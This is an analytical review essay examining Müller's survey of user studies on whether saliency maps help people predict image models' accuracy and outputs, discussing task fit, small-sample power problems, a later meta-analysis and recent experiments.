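Müller's review is the most thorough attempt to explain why saliency maps help in some studies and not in others. Its main explanation is task fit, meaning that maps help when knowing which parts of the input the model relied on is enough to make the forecast. This accounts well for the clearest successes and failures, but only five separate forecasting experiments produced such clear results. Most of the other forecasting experiments fall into a category in which maps sometimes helped and sometimes didn't.

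Small samples could explain many of the disagreements between studies that found a benefit and studies that found none, but not why maps clearly did harm in some experiments and helped a lot in others.

### How Müller gathered the studies

Müller searched for studies in February 2024 and included 68, from 52 publications. Each had to test maps of a real neural network's decisions about images and measure how well people performed a task, not just how much they liked or trusted the maps. The later experiment by Baer and colleagues would not have qualified because it used a simulated AI and curves.

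Database searches found 14 of the 52 publications, and following citations and links to related work found another 25. User studies are hard to find because abstracts often don't mention them, and Müller doesn't claim to have found them all.

Müller set no minimum standard for sample size or analysis, and only 52.9% of the studies reported statistics on people's performance. About half of the publications mainly presented a new technical method and included a user study to evaluate it. In 39.7% of the studies, people classified images or made other decisions themselves rather than forecasting a model's accuracy or outputs.

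### Why the counts overlap

Of the 68 studies, 47 compared maps with a no-map baseline. Müller found some benefit in 55.3% of these, some null effect in 70.2% and some cost in 29.8%. The percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can count in all three categories. For example, the husky experiment by Colin and colleagues counts as a benefit because Grad-CAM helped, and as a null effect because some other methods didn't.

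The counts also leave out the size of each effect. The 21-point gain with Grad-CAM in the husky experiment and the 5.6-point gain that Alqaraawi and colleagues found each count as one benefit. A study in which maps helped overall but did harm in a single condition counts equally as a benefit and a harm. For these reasons, Müller warns readers not to overinterpret the percentages.

Studies with more conditions have more chances to count under each heading. Suppose maps have no effect at all, and researchers compare six kinds of map with a baseline without correcting for the number of comparisons. Each comparison has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit by luck. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one such benefit would be

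$$1 - 0.975^6 \approx 14\%$$

and the chance of at least one apparent cost would be the same.

In 22 of the individual studies Müller lists, people predicted a model's accuracy or output, and Müller coded the effect of saliency maps against a baseline. The table groups these studies by what Müller judged people needed to understand.

| What people needed to understand | Studies | Some benefit | Some null effect | Some cost |
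|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model is biased | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Which features make the model right | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Why the model makes mistakes | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Which features influence the output | 14 | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| All forecasting studies | 22 | 14 | 15 | 6 |

### The case for task fit

Müller first tried to sort the studies by what participants did, such as predicting whether the model was correct or what it would output. That didn't work, because studies with the same task had conflicting results. The best example is the three experiments by Colin and colleagues, in which participants always predicted which of two classes the model would choose. Maps helped with huskies and leaves but not with foxes.

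Müller therefore coded what each study required people to understand, and argued that saliency maps help when they contain that information. With the huskies, people mainly needed to know which part of the image the model used, while with the foxes they also needed to know what it detected there.

Studies of bias detection that didn't involve forecasting give this view more support. In two studies that Müller reviews, Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether they would recommend a model for sale. With maps, people were less likely to recommend a biased model and more likely to recommend a normal one. AI developers also said in interviews that maps helped them find faults in their models.

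However, maps haven't always exposed a model's bias. In the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, people shown maps didn't fully reject the biased models. Müller describes another experiment in which maps didn't always let people tell whether a model relied on an image's content or its caption. Maps should have helped there, because the question seems to be about where the model looked.

Some biases may not show up as a location on a saliency map. Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues, in *Do explanations expose bias?*, had 40 people compare maps from face-recognition models. Two of the models were biased because their training data showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. Such a bias needn't change which part of a face the model uses. "Bias detection" is therefore too broad a category for predicting whether maps will help. Researchers would have to ask what each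 bias does to the map.

### How well task fit sorts the results

The first three rows of the table match Müller's explanation. Maps gave some benefit in all four studies about bias or successful strategies, and in none of the four about mistakes. But six of these eight studies are just three experiments (husky, leaf and fox) that Müller counts twice, once for Colin and colleagues and once for Fel and colleagues, who apparently reused the earlier results for ordinary maps. Müller also coded the fox experiment inconsistently, as showing no effect for one paper and as showing that maps made performance worse for the other.

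Without the duplicates, there are five experiments: one each on huskies, leaves and foxes, and two by Shen and Huang. Shen and Huang's experiments don't entirely fit the explanation, because maps also made it harder to guess mistakes that seemed to come from the background, even though location should have been useful for those.

Another weakness is that Müller derived the categories from the studies after the results were known. Müller acknowledges that what a study required people to understand can only be inferred, which leaves room for error, and the review reports no check by a second coder. After a map fails, it is easy to conclude that the task must have required more than location. If maps had helped with the foxes, someone could have argued just as easily that people only needed to know the model was looking at the ears.

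The largest category, with 14 of the 22 studies, requires understanding which features influence the output. Müller considers this requirement closely matched to what maps can show, yet maps gave some benefit in ten of the studies and none in four.

Part of this conflict comes from how Müller coded the studies:

- Three of the ten benefits, two from *HIVE* and one from Lerman and colleagues, are improvements over random guessing.
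- Park and colleagues showed people written sentences along with the maps and had no group with maps alone.
- In the image-guessing game by Ray, Yao and colleagues, attention maps alone had no significant effect, and explanations helped only in games where players gave them the top rating.

That leaves five studies with a benefit: one by Alipour and colleagues, one by Alqaraawi and colleagues, and the three Rutgers experiments. In all five, people seem to have improved mainly on items the model got wrong. Four of the five used image classifiers, while all four studies without any benefit used VQA models.

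Task fit could explain this difference, since an answer to a question often depends on more than location. The mix of items could also explain some of it, because the classifiers were wrong on 57% to 67% of the items, while the VQA models in the correctness tasks were wrong on slightly less than half. But the mix can't be the whole reason, because Ray, Cogswell and colleagues found that ordinary attention maps didn't help even on the VQA model's mistakes.

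### What would count against task fit

A fair test would need predictions made before anyone knew the results. For example, people who hadn't seen the results could rate whether knowing the location is enough for each task. If the task-fit explanation is right, their ratings should predict where maps help. Müller suggests comparing tasks that look alike but require people to understand different things. Colin and colleagues took a step towards such a rating by calculating similarity scores from image patches, but they did so to explain a failure they had already found.

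The evidence against task fit would be strong if faithful maps repeatedly failed to help when a model relied on a background cue that people didn't know about. It would also be strong if maps repeatedly helped people predict which of two labels a model would choose when the maps for both labels covered the same region. A single study in which maps failed to help would prove little, because small studies often miss real effects.

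An experiment that appeared after Müller's search comes close to the kind of test needed. *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which Hsiao coauthored, tested 68 people on a model that detects vehicles in driving scenes. Participants saw a vehicle the model had detected, then the same picture with part of the vehicle covered, and judged whether the model's output would change. To do this well, they had to know which parts of the vehicle mattered to the model, which is what a saliency map shows.

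Participants did this before and after studying 32 other images, on which colored boxes marked the model's correct detections, misses and false alarms. Some participants also saw saliency maps while studying. Participants' judgments improved after this training (p = 0.009), but by about the same amount with and without maps (p = 0.71).

Qi and colleagues also asked people to click on the vehicles the model would detect and on any other objects it would mistake for vehicles. After training, people predicted more of the false alarms, but maps again added no benefit. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the model would detect and which it would miss. Participants stopped assuming that the model would perform as they did, but their overall understanding of its performance became no more accurate.

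With about 34 people in each group, the covering task can't rule out a benefit of 0.4 standard deviations. But it showed no sign of a benefit, even though saliency maps seem well suited to the question. Eye tracking suggested that people already looked at the parts of the image that mattered to the model.

If that is right, a map must both fit the task and show people something they wouldn't have guessed. Müller similarly concludes that maps may help people learn to classify images themselves if the important features are distinctive but not obvious. For forecasting, this would explain why the husky task worked so well, since most people expect a model to rely on the animal.

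### What researchers compare the maps with

The same result can count as a success or a failure, depending on what it is compared with. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people with maps scored 60.7%, which is 10.7 points above a coin flip, 5.6 points above people without maps and 10.7 points below the score from always guessing the same answer.

Random guessing is the weakest comparison. According to Müller, even in the studies that used it, people shown maps did no better than guessing in some conditions. A group without maps is harder to beat, and harder still if its members also see what the model did, as in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

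Some studies compare maps with confidence scores, which show the probability the model assigns to its output. Müller found that adding maps to these scores sometimes improved performance, sometimes made no difference and once made it worse. Confidence scores can also be too weak a baseline. The bar charts that Chandrasekaran and colleagues used, for example, were nearly uninformative.

Müller counted 25 studies that compared ordinary saliency maps with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, and the ordinary maps did worse in 76% of them. But researchers often designed these studies to show the benefits of a new method, so the comparison may not have been neutral.

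These differences help explain why *HIVE* counts as a success for maps while experiments with a no-map baseline often don't. They don't explain the conflicting results on predicting whether a model is correct, because all five of those studies compared people who saw explanations with people who saw none.

### How small samples split the verdicts

A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. In the experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues, people's scores had a standard deviation of about 10.9 points, so the benefit of 5.6 points was about half a standard deviation:

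$$d = \frac{5.6}{10.9} \approx 0.51$$

There were 32 people with maps and 32 without. The standard error of the difference between two groups of that size is

$$10.9 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{32}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

To reach p < 0.05, the observed difference has to be at least about twice the standard error, or nearly 5.5 points. If the true benefit is 5.6 points, the same experiment would find a significant benefit only about half the time, because chance would push the observed difference below 5.5 in the other repetitions.

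Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.51^2} \approx 60$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the desired power. With 14 or 15 people per group, as in the VQA experiments by Chandrasekaran and colleagues and by Alipour and colleagues, power would be only about one in four if scores varied as much as they did here.

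Suppose five laboratories ran this experiment with 32 people per group, and maps really raised accuracy by 5.6 points. All five would agree about once in 16 times, and more than 60% of the time they would split three to two. A reader might then look for differences in the tasks or maps to explain the conflict, although there were none. The real studies of whether maps help people forecast a model's correctness split in much the same way, with two positive results, two null results and one benefit limited to the model's mistakes.

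Comparing p-values can make two similar results seem to conflict. If a second study of the same size had found a benefit of 3.5 points, its p-value would be about 0.2. A reviewer counting significant results would record one benefit and one null effect, even though the 2.1-point difference between the studies could easily be due to chance.

Low power also makes effects look larger than they are. If the true benefit of maps were only 3 points, a study with 32 people per group would find a significant benefit about one time in five, and only when the measured benefit was nearly 5.5 points or more, almost double the true one. The true benefit in the cat and horse task could therefore be well below 5.6 points. Detecting a 3-point benefit with 80% power would take about 200 people per group.

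Asking each person for more forecasts would be cheaper than recruiting more people. Participants in the cat and horse study made 14 forecasts each. Judging by how often people were right on each type of photo, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 12 points, and the actual standard deviation was slightly lower. With 50 forecasts per person, luck would account for only about 6 points, and about 20 people per group could be enough to detect the same benefit. More people would be needed if they differ in skill.

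Sample size can't explain every conflict. If the true benefit of maps were 5.6 points, a study with 32 people per group would find significant harm less than one time in 10,000, yet Shen and Huang found it in both of their experiments. The 21-point gain in the husky task is far too large to be chance variation around the same small benefit. The true effects of maps must have differed between these experiments, even if many of the smaller differences in the literature are noise.

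### Averaging the effects instead of counting them

A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by combining effect sizes, so a small study that narrowly misses significance still contributes. Müller left this to future reviews. Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of explainable AI (XAI), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 33 studies from 27 articles, but it is about decisions that people make with an AI's help.

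People who received an AI's prediction with an explanation did better than people who had no AI by 0.52 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76). Most of that benefit came from the prediction, since adding an explanation to the prediction improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.16). In the cat and horse experiment, that would be a difference of about one point in the scores. A study would need more than 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small.

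Even this small benefit may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, based on factors such as whether researchers assigned people to groups at random and whether they left out participants or results. The benefit of adding explanations was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06).

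Haag also compared three types of explanation. Attributions added 0.11, similar examples added 0.07, and descriptions of what would have changed the AI's answer made performance slightly worse (−0.02). These differences weren't significant. Attributions include saliency maps and other formats, such as numerical weights, and Haag gives no separate result for images.

None of these figures measures forecasting. Haag excluded 15 articles because participants had to predict what a model would do. Buçinca and colleagues had already found that forecasting and decision tasks can give different results for the same explanations, so a small average effect on decisions doesn't mean that the effect on forecasts is also small.

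The meta-analysis shows how a few results can make a literature look more divided than it is. Chance could not account for about half of the variation in the added benefit of explanations. When Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, that share fell to 15%, while the average benefit barely changed. Removing a few results probably wouldn't reconcile the forecasting experiments as easily, because their significant effects range from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 21.

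Haag interprets these results using cognitive fit theory, an older idea that people solve problems better when the form of the information suits the task. The theory closely resembles Müller's task fit. But Haag didn't rate how well each explanation suited its task, so the meta-analysis doesn't test the theory and adds little support for Müller's explanation.

### Forecasting experiments since the review

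Researchers seem to have published few experiments since February 2024 in which people forecast a model's behavior on images. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of saliency map but did not test forecasts made without a map, and Baer and colleagues used curves instead of images. Of the experiments discussed here, only Qi and colleagues' compared forecasts about images made with and without maps.

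No experiment seems to have tested whether saliency maps help people predict the accuracy or outputs of current general-purpose multimodal models, which take in images and text and write free-form answers. The results for classifiers and older VQA models may not carry over. Those models chose from a fixed list of answers and gave each answer a single score, which a map could explain. Current models write an answer piece by piece, so researchers would first have to decide which part of it the map should explain.

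The closest work on a recent model is *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), which presents a model that answers questions about a document page. The model highlights the areas relevant to the question and draws a rectangle around the place where it found the answer. In a small user study, participants could tell right predictions from wrong ones and often find the correct answer from the visual explanations alone.

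None of the study's three main findings compares people with and without explanations, so they don't show how much the explanations helped. The task also suits this kind of explanation unusually well, because people can read the answer themselves if the rectangle surrounds the words that give it.

*Believing without Seeing* (2025) tested a task closer to predicting whether a model is correct, but without saliency maps. Participants judged whether a vision-language model had correctly answered a question about an image. They saw the question, the answer and a written explanation, but not the image, as if they were relying on the model for visual information. Some also saw a score for the explanation's quality.

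Even older models can be hard to study. Sieker and colleagues looked for VQA models that explain their answers in writing, but had to drop several because the code was missing or didn't run, or because the developers couldn't supply the models' outputs.
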